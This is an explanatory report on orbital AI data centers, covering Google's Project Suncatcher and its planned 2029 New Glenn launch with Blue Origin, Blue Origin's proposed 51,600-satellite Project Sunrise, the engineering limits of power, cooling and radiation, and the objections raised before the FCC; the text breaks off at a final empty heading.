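# Blue Origin as Google's launch provider and rival in orbital AI computing

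## What is an orbital data center, and who are the four companies?

An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry computer chips and run computing jobs on electricity from their own solar panels. So far companies have tested the idea only at small scale, as *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) notes, but several now plan constellations, groups of satellites designed to work as one system. Google's effort is called Project Suncatcher. On November 19, 2026, Google chose Blue Origin, the rocket company that Jeff Bezos founded, to launch a set of Suncatcher satellites in early 2029. Blue Origin also plans its own computing constellation, Project Sunrise, so it may later compete with Google. The third company, SpaceX, is Elon Musk's rocket company, which sells launches and also wants to run computers in orbit. The fourth, Amazon,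 which Bezos also founded, is a large cloud provider and one of Blue Origin's biggest customers.

### Why anyone wants computers in orbit

The main attraction of orbital data centers is access to electricity. Data centers in the United States alone may need more than 100 gigawatts by 2035, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Each new data center on the ground needs land and a grid connection, and often new power plants and transmission lines. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) argues for putting data centers in orbit because they would generate power where they use it and need none of these.

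Sunlight is also more plentiful in orbit. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) set out Project Suncatcher in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. They write that a solar panel in the right orbit collects up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at a middle latitude on Earth, which loses output to night, cloud and a low Sun. Engineers have proposed solar power stations in space for decades, but getting the power down to Earth was always the hard part. Google's design uses the power in orbit and sends down only the results of the computing.

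Orbital data centers need large solar panels for the amount of computing they provide. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) assumes that each square meter of panel generates 400 watts and that one rack (a cabinet of servers) of Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses 120 kilowatts. One rack therefore needs about 300 square meters of panel, slightly larger than a tennis court. A gigawatt of computing would take more than 8,000 such racks.

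Although space is cold, satellites are hard to cool because there is no air or water to carry heat away. They can only radiate it from their surfaces. A surface at 60 °C radiates at most about 700 watts per square meter, so a 120-kilowatt rack needs at least 170 square meters of radiating surface, before counting the heat that the radiator absorbs from the Sun and Earth. Radiative cooling saves water, and *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* lists it among the benefits of orbit, but the radiators add mass, which raises launch costs.

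Radiation gradually damages chips and can also flip individual bits. Google's team tested one of its TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips) in a proton beam. The memory began to behave irregularly at almost three times the dose the team expects over a five-year mission behind shielding. Based on the test, silent errors, in which the chip returns a wrong answer without warning, would occur about nine times per chip per year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues judge that rate probably acceptable for running a finished model, but leave open whether it is acceptable for training one, where an undetected error can spread through the rest of the job.

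Repair is difficult because no technician is there to replace a dead board. Every kilogram also costs money to launch. Musk estimates that a gigawatt of orbital computing would weigh about 10,000 tons, a figure that *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* adopts. Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket can lift 45 metric tons to low Earth orbit, according to the Luxembourg Space Agency's *Blue Origin*, so launching that gigawatt would take more than 220 flights.

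### Sun-synchronous orbit

A satellite in an ordinary low orbit can spend more than a third of each lap in Earth's shadow. A dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit avoids nearly all of that shadow. The satellite passes near the poles, roughly above the line between day and night, and the Sun stays to one side.

Holding that position all year takes some help from the planet. Earth travels around the Sun, so the direction of sunlight shifts by about one degree a day, and an orbit with a fixed plane would be edge-on to the Sun after three months. But Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. At the right tilt the plane turns exactly once a year and keeps pace with the Sun. For a circular orbit at distance *a* from Earth's center, the required tilt *i*, measured from the equator, follows from

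cos *i* ≈ −(*a* / 12,352 km)^3.5

This gives 97.4 degrees at an altitude of 500 km and 103.7 degrees at 1,800 km. These tilts almost exactly match the limits in Blue Origin's application for Project Sunrise, which covers altitudes of 500 to 1,800 km and tilts of 97 to 104 degrees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin reveals 51,600 satellite space data center plans*. Google, Blue Origin's launch customer, wants the same kind of orbit, and its example design flies at 650 km, within that altitude range.

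The sunlight is not quite constant. Because Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite at 650 km still passes through the edge of Earth's shadow on each orbit for part of the year. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference* assumes no eclipses at 1,000 km, while Google's paper describes the sunlight as "near-continuous", which is more accurate for low orbits. The orbit also means a longer delay in reaching some places on the ground.

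### Optical links

Large AI jobs run on many chips that constantly exchange data, so computing satellites need very fast connections to one another. Optical links use lasers to send data between satellites, and commercial ones run at 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want about 10 terabits per second, at least a hundred times as fast.

They propose to do this by flying the satellites close together. Because a laser beam spreads as it travels, the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance, so halving the gap quadruples the signal. The fast transceivers in ordinary data centers need hundreds of times more light than a typical long-range link in space delivers. They would get enough light at separations of a few hundred kilometers or less, and at a few kilometers, several beams can run side by side to multiply the capacity further.

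Google's example cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometer, and the distance between neighbors varies from roughly 100 to 200 meters. No constellation has flown in such a tight formation. The team has sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction over a short path in a laboratory, which is about a twelfth of the target rate.

### Dedicated launches and rideshares

On a rideshare launch, many customers share one rocket. Each pays for part of its capacity, and the rocket company generally sets the orbit and the date. A dedicated launch is sold to one customer, who picks the orbit and pays for the whole rocket, even if it isn't full. A dedicated launch suits a cluster of satellites that must fly in formation, since they all have to end up in the same orbit.

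The 2029 mission will be Google's first dedicated heavy-lift flight for Suncatcher, according to Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026). A heavy-lift rocket can put roughly 20 to 50 metric tons into low Earth orbit. A dedicated launch has one buyer but can still carry satellites from several owners. On November 25, 2026, Blue Origin announced two dedicated New Glenn launches for the satellite maker EnduroSat, which will fill them with its own customers' satellites.

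### Who does what

Selling AI from orbit takes several kinds of businesses. Some make the chips and the satellites that carry them. A rocket company launches the satellites, and a communications network moves data between them and the ground. A cloud service then rents out the computing, much of which would go to running AI models.

In the table, "owns" means that a company designs or operates the thing itself, even if a contractor manufactures it.

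| Stage | Google | Blue Origin | SpaceX | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Owns (TPU) | None | Buys (mainly Nvidia) | Owns (Trainium) |
| Satellites | Plans (Suncatcher); first prototype in orbit | Plans (Project Sunrise, up to 51,600) | Owns about 10,000 for communications; plans up to one million for computing | Owns more than 200 for communications (spring 2026) |
| Launch | Buys (SpaceX, Blue Origin) | Owns (New Glenn) | Owns (Falcon 9, Starship) | Buys (Blue Origin, SpaceX, ULA, Arianespace) |
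| Communications network | Plans laser links inside its clusters, with radio to the ground for a pilot | Plans (TeraWave) | Owns (Starlink) | Owns (Leo) |
| Cloud service | Owns (Google Cloud) | Plans (computing on Project Sunrise) | Owns data centers, through xAI | Owns (AWS) |
| AI models | Owns (Gemini) | None | Owns (Grok, through xAI) | Owns (Nova) |

SpaceX comes closest to owning the whole chain, which economists call vertical integration. It already had rockets and the Starlink internet network, which has 10,000 active satellites according to The News International's *Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin lands massive Amazon deal for 120 rocket launches* (2026). Its merger with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 added models and data centers, leaving chips as the clearest gap.

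In the table, Google and Amazon both have chips, a cloud service and models, but no rocket. Amazon's chip business is already big, with 1.4 million Trainium2 chips delivered, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026). Amazon had more than 100 launches under contract with several rocket companies, including ULA (United Launch Alliance) and Europe's Arianespace (Amazon, 2026), before it ordered another 120 from Blue Origin on December 3, 2026.

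Blue Origin is the reverse case. It has a rocket, but at every other stage it has either a plan or nothing. Google is a natural customer because each company has what the other lacks. They compete in the satellite row, where both intend to put computers in orbit. For now, they are rivals only in their plans. Blue Origin has a license application but no computing satellites. Google has one prototype, launched with the satellite company Planet Labs on a SpaceX rocket in October 2026. Beals (2026), in *We're partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*, still calls the project a "long-term moonshot".

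### Who owns Blue Origin and Amazon

Blue Origin and Amazon are separate companies, but they are easy to confuse because Jeff Bezos founded both and Amazon buys rockets from Blue Origin. His position in the two companies is very different.

Bezos funded Blue Origin, a private company, by himself for 26 years before he began seeking outside investors in July 2026, according to Popa's *Bezos opens Blue Origin to outside investors at last* (2026). On December 7 the company announced its first outside funding, a round of more than $10 billion. The round valued the company at more than $140 billion, including the new money, according to The News International's *Nvidia and OpenAI join Blue Origin's $10 billion raise* (2026). *Blue Origin Raises More Than $10 Billion in First Outside Round* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and several investment firms among the investors. Bezos put in $2 billion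 of the total, which brought his spending on Blue Origin since 2000 to about $30 billion.

Blue Origin has not published each investor's stake. If all the money bought new shares at the announced valuation, the round amounts to about 7 percent of the company, and the investors other than Bezos together hold about 6 percent, which includes Amazon's stake. Employees also have an undisclosed number of stock options. Bezos very probably still owns around 90 percent of Blue Origin.

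Amazon is publicly traded, and Bezos owns a minority of its shares. He stepped down as chief executive in 2021 and is now executive chairman and the largest shareholder, with about 8 percent of the company according to Fortune (2026). Other reports say 9 percent. Both figures are correct because Bezos can vote more shares than he can sell. In November 2025 he could vote 964.3 million shares but sell only about 883.3 million, according to TheWrap's *Jeff Bezos Continues Amazon Stock Sell-Off as Ownership Stake Hits 9%*. Both numbers have since fallen. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* reports that Amazon's 2026 proxy statement lists him with 950.4 million shares, just under 8.9 percent. After his charitable gifts this year, he still holds more than 878 million shares, according to *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026). That is about 8.2 percent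 of the company.

Every Amazon share carries one vote, so Bezos cannot decide a shareholder vote alone. He would also profit if Amazon overpaid Blue Origin. For each extra dollar, he would lose about 8 cents as an Amazon shareholder and gain around 90 cents as the owner of Blue Origin.

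## What is Google paying Blue Origin to launch?

Google is paying Blue Origin to put several satellites into orbit in the first quarter of 2029, each with about as much computing as one rack in a data center. Google has only one prototype in orbit today, which runs one chip for about 20 minutes at a time. The 2029 satellites are part of a design that Google published in November 2025, and the company has tested only parts of it so far.

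### Satellites in close formation

Some proposals for orbital data centers call for a single structure too big for any rocket, which people or robots would have to assemble in space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues chose many smaller satellites instead. Google could launch these fully assembled and keep adding more, but it would have to make separate spacecraft work together like one computer. Heat pipes in each satellite would carry heat from the TPUs to radiators.

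The 81 satellites in Google's example cluster have to stay close together for the laser links. Using thrusters alone to hold them in place would burn a lot of fuel, so Google looked for orbits that keep them together with little thrust. All 81 satellites take the same time to circle Earth, but those around the center follow slightly elliptical paths. A satellite on such a path pulls ahead of the center while it flies lower and drops back while it flies higher. Once per orbit, it traces a small ellipse around the center that is twice as long as it is high. The whole cluster fits into an ellipse about 2 km long and 1 km high.

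The satellites all fly in the same orbital plane. In a dawn-dusk orbit, that plane roughly faces the Sun, so the satellites are side by side and don't shade one another.

The pattern would repeat forever without any fuel if Earth's gravity were perfectly even and nothing else disturbed the satellites, but Earth's bulge at the equator slowly pulls the cluster out of shape. The team calculated that a tiny change to the proportions of the ellipse would reduce this drift to less than 3 meters per second per year for a satellite one kilometer from the center, which small thrusters can easily correct. The calculation is simple, however, and differences in air drag between satellites would add to the drift.

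Collisions are a more serious worry, since a satellite that loses control may have neighbors only 100 meters away. The team suggests the satellites could also swing gently from side to side, partly to stay clear of one another without steering. It plans to use machine learning in the software that controls the formation.

### Laboratory tests of the links and chips

Google's laser links would use ordinary data-center transceivers. Each sends 400 gigabits per second on its own wavelength of infrared light, so 24 of them sharing one 10-centimeter telescope would carry 9.6 terabits per second.

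Several beams can run side by side at short range because each one needs a smaller lens. In the best case, a beam with radius *a* and wavelength *λ* can cover a distance of

*L* = π*a*² / *λ*

before it spreads too far. At Google's wavelength of 1.55 micrometers, a 10-centimeter lens reaches about 5 km. A lens half as wide reaches only a quarter as far, about 1.25 km, but four of them fit into the same space. At 320 meters there is room for 16 lenses, which could in principle carry about 150 terabits per second.

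The team's 800-gigabit bench test used off-the-shelf parts and carried as much data as two of the 24 channels would. The test showed that the approach can work through open air, but the equipment didn't have to aim at a moving satellite. At 5 km, the beam would have to stay within about 5 millimeters of its target. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that commercial satellite lasers already aim that precisely.

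The proton-beam test took place at the University of California, Davis, in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. The chip, a sixth-generation TPU called Trillium, ran memory tests, calculations and a transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots. The team also tested the server that controls the chip.

Behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, the team expects a dose of about 150 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) per year in orbit, or 750 over a five-year mission. The memory problems began at 2,000 rads, but the other tests ran correctly up to 15,000 rads, 20 times the expected mission dose, and radiation damage did not permanently disable the chip.

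Temporary errors were much more common. The table converts the measured doses into rates, assuming 150 rads per year and a chip that runs all the time.

| Error | Average dose per event | Expected rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in the TPU's calculations | about 17 rads | 9 per year |
| Memory error that stops the job | about 44 rads | 3 or 4 per year |
| Crash of the TPU | about 5,000 rads | 1 in 33 years |
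| Crash caused by the server's processor | about 450 rads | 1 in 3 years |
| Crash caused by the server's memory | about 400 rads | 1 in 2.7 years |

NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026) reports that each satellite will eventually carry dozens of TPUs. At these rates, a cluster of 81 satellites with 50 TPUs each would have a silent error about every 15 minutes. The team estimates that such errors would affect only about one answer in three million. However, a training job that used the whole cluster would have to catch or tolerate nearly 100 of them a day.

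A proton beam doesn't fully reproduce the radiation in space. Cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, and the beam delivers radiation much faster than a satellite would receive it. At its highest intensity, the beam delivers the five-year dose in 45 seconds.

### The prototype in orbit

Google originally planned to start with two prototype satellites, to launch by early 2027, but it sent up a single satellite before them. Planet Labs, a company that photographs Earth from space, built the satellite with Google, and it flew on SpaceX's Transporter-18 rideshare, as Beals announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026). The Falcon 9 rocket took off from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on October 1, 2026.

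The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. Travis Beals, who leads Project Suncatcher, told NPR that it is "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space. The goal is to operate it for a year.

The chips first had to survive the launch. A rocket subjects a satellite to up to 10 times the force of gravity and can subject individual parts to 50 to 100 times, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*. Before the flight, the team shook the satellite in all three directions and tested it in a vacuum chamber that imitates the temperatures of space.

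The satellite can't run its chips for long in orbit. According to *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026), its panels generate up to 1 kilowatt, enough to run only one TPU at a time for about 20 minutes. NPR gives 15 minutes and says heat is the limit. The accounts are compatible because nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat. In *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space*, Beals (2026) calls cooling "a crucial research challenge". The radiators are already among the heaviest parts of the prototype.

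After about three weeks of checks, the team sent the satellite a prompt as it passed over a ground station. The prompt asked Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, to write a haiku from the perspective of a TPU orbiting Earth. The poem came back while the satellite was over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The team then asked for limericks and reports on the satellite's systems.

Google announced the haiku on October 30. *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) describes it as the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit. The startup Starcloud had already used another powerful AI chip, an Nvidia H100, to run one of Google's models on a satellite it launched in November 2025.

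The haiku shows that at least one TPU survived the launch and can run a complete model on solar power. Google said it would next test how the chips perform under heat and radiation, but has not yet published results. The prototype may not reveal much about silent errors. At the laboratory rates, one chip running for 20 minutes on every orbit would have only about two such errors a year, too few to check the estimate closely. Long-term wear and cooling should be easier to study, because the satellite can measure them whether or not an error occurs.

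A lone satellite also can't test links between satellites or formation flight. If the chips hold up, Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them. Planet says they will fly in tandem. They are small demonstration satellites based on Planet's new Owl design, with larger solar panels, according to de Selding's *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers*. The pair will test only one connection, whereas a satellite in the middle of the 81-satellite cluster has eight close neighbors that all move relative to it.

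### The agreement of November 19

Google booked a launch with Blue Origin before flying the pair of satellites planned as its previous step. Blue Origin says the two companies "have entered into a launch services agreement", a contract to carry a customer's payload to a stated orbit. The launch is planned for the first quarter of 2029 on a New Glenn rocket. Each satellite should have computing capacity comparable to a data center rack, according to EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026). The Chinese news brief TMTPost's *谷歌选择蓝色起源“新格伦”火箭执行太空AI计算项目发射任务* adds that a dedicated flight will take several satellites to a sun-synchronous orbit.

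The terms Google and Blue Origin have announced cover only transport, although Beals writes in Google's announcement that Google is "partnering" with Blue Origin, which could suggest that they will develop the satellites together. Jewett (2026), in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, more plainly describes the deal as an order for a launch.

Google also calls the mission its "first" heavy-lift launch for Suncatcher. It evidently hopes for more, but that wording doesn't commit Google to buying later launches from Blue Origin.

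The companies have not disclosed several terms that would show how closely the contract ties them together:

- They have not given a price, so outsiders can't tell whether Google received a discount or what it will pay per satellite.
- They have not said how many satellites will fly. "Several" could mean three or more than a dozen.
- Google may or may not have options for more flights. An option would let it reserve later launches on terms agreed now, without having to buy them.
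- Neither company has said whether the deal is exclusive. Google used SpaceX for its prototype and has also held talks with SpaceX about Suncatcher.
- The remedies for delay are unknown. Launch contracts often let either side postpone for some time without a penalty, and some let the customer cancel after a long delay. These terms could matter here, since a New Glenn exploded in May 2026, as PBS News reported.

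The announcement therefore documents one purchase. It is not evidence that Google has chosen Blue Origin as its main launch company or that Blue Origin has promised Google priority over other customers.

### Why rack-sized satellites need a bigger rocket

Google hasn't said how much power its rack-sized satellites will use, but an Nvidia Blackwell rack uses 120 kilowatts, 120 times the prototype's maximum. By the same rough figures, a satellite using that much power would need about 300 square meters of solar panels, up from about 2.5, and at least 170 square meters of radiators, up from less than 2.

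A 120-kilowatt satellite would weigh roughly 2.5 to 4.5 tons if it had the same ratio of weight to solar power as SpaceX's Starlink satellites. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the Starlink v2 mini, which weighs 575 kg, has about 28 kilowatts of solar power. The older Starlink v1 weighs 260 kg and has about 7 kilowatts. Starlink satellites carry communications equipment rather than racks of chips, so the real weight could be well outside this range.

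New Glenn's 45-ton capacity would be enough for 10 to 18 satellites of that weight. The 2029 flight will probably carry fewer. A rocket bound for a sun-synchronous orbit can lift less because it flies close to the poles and gets no help from Earth's eastward rotation.

A rocket may run out of room before it reaches its weight limit, because the panels and radiators have to fold up inside the fairing, the shell that protects the payload during launch. Blue Origin says New Glenn's fairing is seven meters wide, compared with 5.2 meters for Falcon 9, so it has about 80 percent more floor area. Google's team had already identified the limited volume of SpaceX's Falcon rockets as an obstacle to launching at the scale Suncatcher would eventually need.

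A Falcon 9 could probably still carry one or two rack-sized satellites, but a heavy-lift rocket can deliver a whole group at once to the same orbit, where the satellites can form a cluster.

### Why one flight is still an experiment

Even 18 satellites would be less than a quarter the size of Google's example cluster. At 120 kilowatts each, they would use about 2 megawatts, or 0.2 percent of the power of a one-gigawatt data center. Google could add that much computing on the ground with a few rows of racks.

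The launch is also a small expense for Google, which expects capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, according to NPR. If the flight cost a hypothetical $200 million, it would be about 0.1 percent of that. The satellites and chips would cost more, but Google can afford the mission without being confident that orbital computing will be profitable.

Beals told NPR in October 2026 that he thought it would take more than five years for computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground. The New Glenn flight is due less than two and a half years after that interview, before he expects orbital computing to be cheaper. Bonk (2026), in *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers*, accordingly describes the whole project as an experiment.

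The engineering is unfinished too. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a review of the field, says many challenges remain before orbital systems can provide reliable AI services at scale, and recommends more testing in orbit. One challenge is repairs. The simplest solution is to carry spares, but they add weight. Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that maintenance in space could be 10 or even 100 times as costly and complex.

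Communication with the ground is another challenge. The fastest laser link from low orbit to the ground that Google's team cites, a 2023 NASA experiment, carried 200 gigabits per second. Google wants about 50 times that between two neighboring satellites. The slower ground link matters less for chatbots, whose questions and answers are small, than for jobs that need large amounts of data from Earth.

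Google has reasons to book a rocket before it has solved these problems. Satellites and launches take years to arrange, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue for starting on early milestones before launch prices fall. They hope prices will reach $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching a satellite could cost about as much per kilowatt as powering a data center on the ground. A group of rack-sized satellites would also let Google test how cooling, links and formation flight work together, which it can't do by testing the parts separately.

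Google will have limited time to learn from the earlier pair of satellites. It will have about two years to use the results if they launch early in 2027, but little more than one if they launch at the end of that year. By then, it will probably have to be building the satellites for New Glenn.

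## What is Blue Origin planning for itself?

Blue Origin plans to run its own orbital data centers, on a far larger scale than anything Google has announced. On March 19, 2026, eight months before agreeing to launch Google's satellites, it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to fly up to 51,600 computing satellites under the name Project Sunrise. The FCC licenses commercial satellites' use of radio in the United States. Only about 15,000 satellites of all kinds are in orbit today, according to Earthjustice's *Coalition Calls for Rigorous Federal Review of Space-Based Data Center Proposals*.

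### The satellites and their orbits

In Blue Origin's *Application* (2026), the satellites fly in circular sun-synchronous orbits. About 300 to 1,000 of them follow one another around each ring, or orbital plane, so the full constellation would need between 52 and 172 planes.

If the satellites are evenly spaced, neighbors in a ring would be about 43 to 171 km apart, depending on the ring's altitude and how many satellites it holds. That is too far for the side-by-side laser beams that Google hopes to use within its much tighter clusters. Sunrise therefore looks better suited to jobs that fit on one satellite, such as running a trained AI model, than to training a large model across many satellites. Blue Origin hasn't said which kind of work it plans to do.

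The satellites would send their data by laser, both to one another and to other networks. Blue Origin would use radio mainly to track the satellites, check their health and send them commands, especially just after launch, in emergencies and at the end of their lives. It would use this radio band on a "non-interference, non-protected basis", which means it must not disturb other users and can't complain if they disturb its satellites.

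The FCC licenses radio but not lasers, so its authority over Blue Origin's 51,600 planned data centers comes from the small amount of radio the company needs to control them.

### Chips, power, cost and customers

Blue Origin does not say which chips it would use, how much power each satellite would supply, what the system would cost or who its customers would be. Without knowing the power per satellite, outsiders can't tell how much computing Blue Origin is proposing. If every satellite had 1 kilowatt, like Google's prototype, Sunrise would have about 52 megawatts, as much as one mid-sized data center on the ground. At 120 kilowatts each, enough for one Nvidia rack, it would have more than 6 gigawatts.

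The gaps exist partly because Blue Origin hasn't finished designing the satellites. The company writes that the design is "currently being matured" and asks the FCC to accept the application even if it is incomplete. It intends to revise its plan for limiting space debris as the design develops, and it has submitted a sample of the orbits instead of a full list.

SpaceX had applied for its own, much larger system a few weeks before Blue Origin filed. The consulting firm Frost & Sullivan thinks Blue Origin is more interested in "staking a claim" than in showing that it can match SpaceX's Starlink network, according to Saha in *‘Blue Origin is not simply reacting to SpaceX’*. The unfinished design fits that view, but it would also fit a serious project at an early stage.

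### The request to skip the deadlines

Under the FCC's usual deployment milestones, an operator must launch half of its satellites within six years of receiving its license and the rest within nine. For Sunrise, that would mean launching 25,800 satellites in the first six years, or almost 12 a day, and then launching at twice that rate for three years. Blue Origin would need far more New Glenn flights than it has ever managed.

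Blue Origin has asked the FCC to waive these deadlines and the bond an operator forfeits by missing them. The bond rises from $1 million to $5 million, which is small compared with the price of a heavy-lift launch. The deadlines matter more, because an operator that misses one can lose permission for the satellites it hasn't launched.

Blue Origin gives two main reasons. The first is that the rules are meant to prevent "spectrum warehousing", which means obtaining the right to use radio frequencies and then leaving them idle. Blue Origin would claim no priority for Sunrise over other users of its band, so it argues that it would have no spectrum to hoard. The second reason is that the FCC itself proposed in October 2025 to revise the rules, and acknowledged that a bond has limited benefit when a system doesn't shut out other users.

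For similar reasons, Blue Origin wants to skip the FCC's usual processing round. In a processing round, the FCC sets a deadline for competitors to apply for the same band and then considers the applications together, so that the first applicant can't shut out the rest.

The argument is convincing for radio, but it doesn't cover crowding in orbit. If Sunrise is licensed, other operators might have to plan around thousands of satellites that never fly, even though the license would not give Blue Origin exclusive use of the dawn-dusk orbits.

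Meanwhile, the FCC has been changing its rules. In August 2026, its chairman, Brendan Carr, defended an order overhauling satellite licensing after lawmakers from both parties on the House Science Committee had asked the agency to postpone it (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order*).

### TeraWave

Sunrise depends on TeraWave, a second constellation that Blue Origin hasn't launched either. The company announced TeraWave in January 2026 as a communications network for businesses, data centers and governments, with planned speeds of up to 6 terabits per second. It would have more than 5,000 satellites, according to AI Magazine's *Project Sunrise*.

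A customer's request would go from the ground to TeraWave, then by laser to a Sunrise satellite, which would do the computing and send the answer back the same way. Because Sunrise's own radio is for controlling the satellites, they would be of little use to customers without a network like TeraWave. Blue Origin also mentions routing data through "other mesh backhaul networks", which could let it use another company's satellites if TeraWave is late, but it doesn't name any.

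Blue Origin hopes to start launching TeraWave in the fourth quarter of 2027, a target that EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center* also gave in October. It was still seeking FCC clearance in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026). The company has not announced a date for the first Sunrise satellite. A useful service before 2029 looks unlikely, since Blue Origin would have to finish designing the satellites and have a network in place to carry their data.

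### What Bezos and Limp expect

Bezos is confident that orbital data centers will work, but doesn't expect them soon. In May 2026 he joked to CNBC about Musk's habit of setting short deadlines. He said forecasts of two to three years were "probably a little ambitious" and that nobody knew exactly how long it would take.

He thinks the problem is cost, not demand. He said companies will need as much capacity on the ground as they can arrange in the near term, because AI chips and launches are still too expensive for orbit to replace it. Launch costs would have to fall by a factor of 10, according to a second report on his remarks (Quartz, 2026).

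The price of chips limits how much money free sunlight can save. Bezos said that energy makes up less than 15 percent of the total cost of owning a data center. Even if power in orbit cost nothing, an operator would save less than 15 percent, and those savings would have to pay for the launch, solar panels and radiators. If everything except energy became half as expensive, energy's share would rise to about 26 percent and orbit would look more attractive.

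Blue Origin is more optimistic in its FCC application, where it says orbital data centers "fundamentally lower the marginal cost of compute capacity" compared with those on the ground. That is compatible with Bezos's remarks if "marginal cost" means the cost of running a satellite already in orbit. A customer would also have to help pay for building and launching the satellite, which Bezos considers too expensive.

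Blue Origin's chief executive, Dave Limp, told employees in the spring that launching much more often would "take a lot of capital", more than "just one investor" could provide, according to Ars Technica's *Blue Origin may need external funding to hit ambitious launch targets* (2026).

### New money, but no announced customers

Blue Origin has since found other investors. In July it was seeking about $10 billion at a valuation of $130 billion, according to Dina's *Bezos's Blue Origin takes outside money at $130bn* (2026). The round it announced on December 7 raised slightly more, at a higher valuation. The investment firm Coatue led it with Bezos, according to GeekRadar's *Blue Origin raises over $10 billion* (2026).

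The News International reports that the money is for more New Glenn flights and for orbital networks. Both would help Sunrise, but Blue Origin has not said how much, if any, will go to the computing satellites themselves.

Two of the investors could be useful partners. Nvidia sells the most widely used AI chips, and OpenAI buys enormous amounts of computing. But neither has announced a contract to supply or use Sunrise, and both could be interested only in Blue Origin's rockets. Blue Origin has not announced a test satellite for Sunrise or any customer that has reserved capacity.

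### Astronomers' objections

The American Astronomical Society, which has more than 8,500 members, asked the FCC on May 19 to reject the application. The dawn-dusk orbit that makes Sunrise attractive for computing also causes much of the problem for astronomers. Most satellites in low orbit enter Earth's shadow soon after dusk and become invisible. Sunrise satellites would be in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time, so they would be visible from many observatories all night, according to the American Astronomical Society (2026). The society says the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which repeatedly photographs the whole southern sky, could not avoid so many satellites by pointing elsewhere.

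The satellites' radiators would also glow in infrared, a problem that painting the satellites black would not solve. At 60 °C, a radiator glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, which infrared telescopes on the ground use because air is fairly transparent to it. The society fears that the combined glow could blind sensitive instruments that study stars and planets outside the solar system.

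Radio astronomers are concerned about interference. Transmitters produce weak signals at multiples of their main frequency, and some of these could fall in bands that regulators protect for radio telescopes. Computers also emit radio noise, and Sunrise would put them on as many as 51,600 satellites. The society wants a study of the combined effect before the FCC waives the processing round.

It also objects to Blue Origin's plan to dispose of the satellites by letting them burn up in the atmosphere. Burning aluminum leaves fine alumina particles that could affect clouds and the planet's heat balance. If the satellites lasted five years, the mission length Google assumes for its own, an average of about 28 would burn up each day once the constellation was complete.

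Debris that survives re-entry could hurt people on the ground. The FCC generally wants any surviving piece to hit with less than 15 joules of energy, about as much as a one-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 meters. According to the society, Blue Origin hasn't provided the formal debris assessment that would show whether its satellites meet this limit. A satellite that fails before its operator can bring it down also poses a risk in orbit, because the air at 1,800 km is so thin that the satellite will stay up for many centuries.

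In its application, Blue Origin answers some of this in general terms, promising to work with astronomers to make the satellites less bright, to keep its radio signals from interfering with others and to update the debris plan. The society welcomes the promise on brightness but notes that it includes no technical details or binding limits. Neither side can calculate how bright the satellites will be until Blue Origin settles the size of the satellites and their radiators.

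### The environmental petition

A second group of opponents wants the FCC to consider all the proposed orbital data centers together. On July 8, 2026, DarkSky International, Environment America and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility filed the *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications*. The nonprofit law firm Earthjustice represents them. The petition covers proposals from SpaceX, Blue Origin and the startups Starcloud and Cowboy Space, according to Slashdot's *Orbital Datacenter Plans Need an Environmental Review, FCC Told*.

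The coalition wants the FCC to stop granting licenses until it has studied the combined effects of launches, re-entries, collisions and light pollution. Earthjustice argues that the FCC has always approved satellites without an environmental review and has never considered their cumulative effects. That mattered less in 2015, when about 1,400 active satellites were in orbit.

The dispute is about the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. The FCC would make its decision in the United States, but the satellites would operate in space, and some of the effects would occur in the atmosphere or on the ground. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) calls this a novel legal question.

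The FCC did not respond when E&E News asked about the petition. SpaceX (2026) had already answered similar demands in March. It rejected "misplaced calls" to regulate satellites in space under the act, but offered to deploy its system in phases and monitor the effects on the atmosphere.

### The application's status in December 2026

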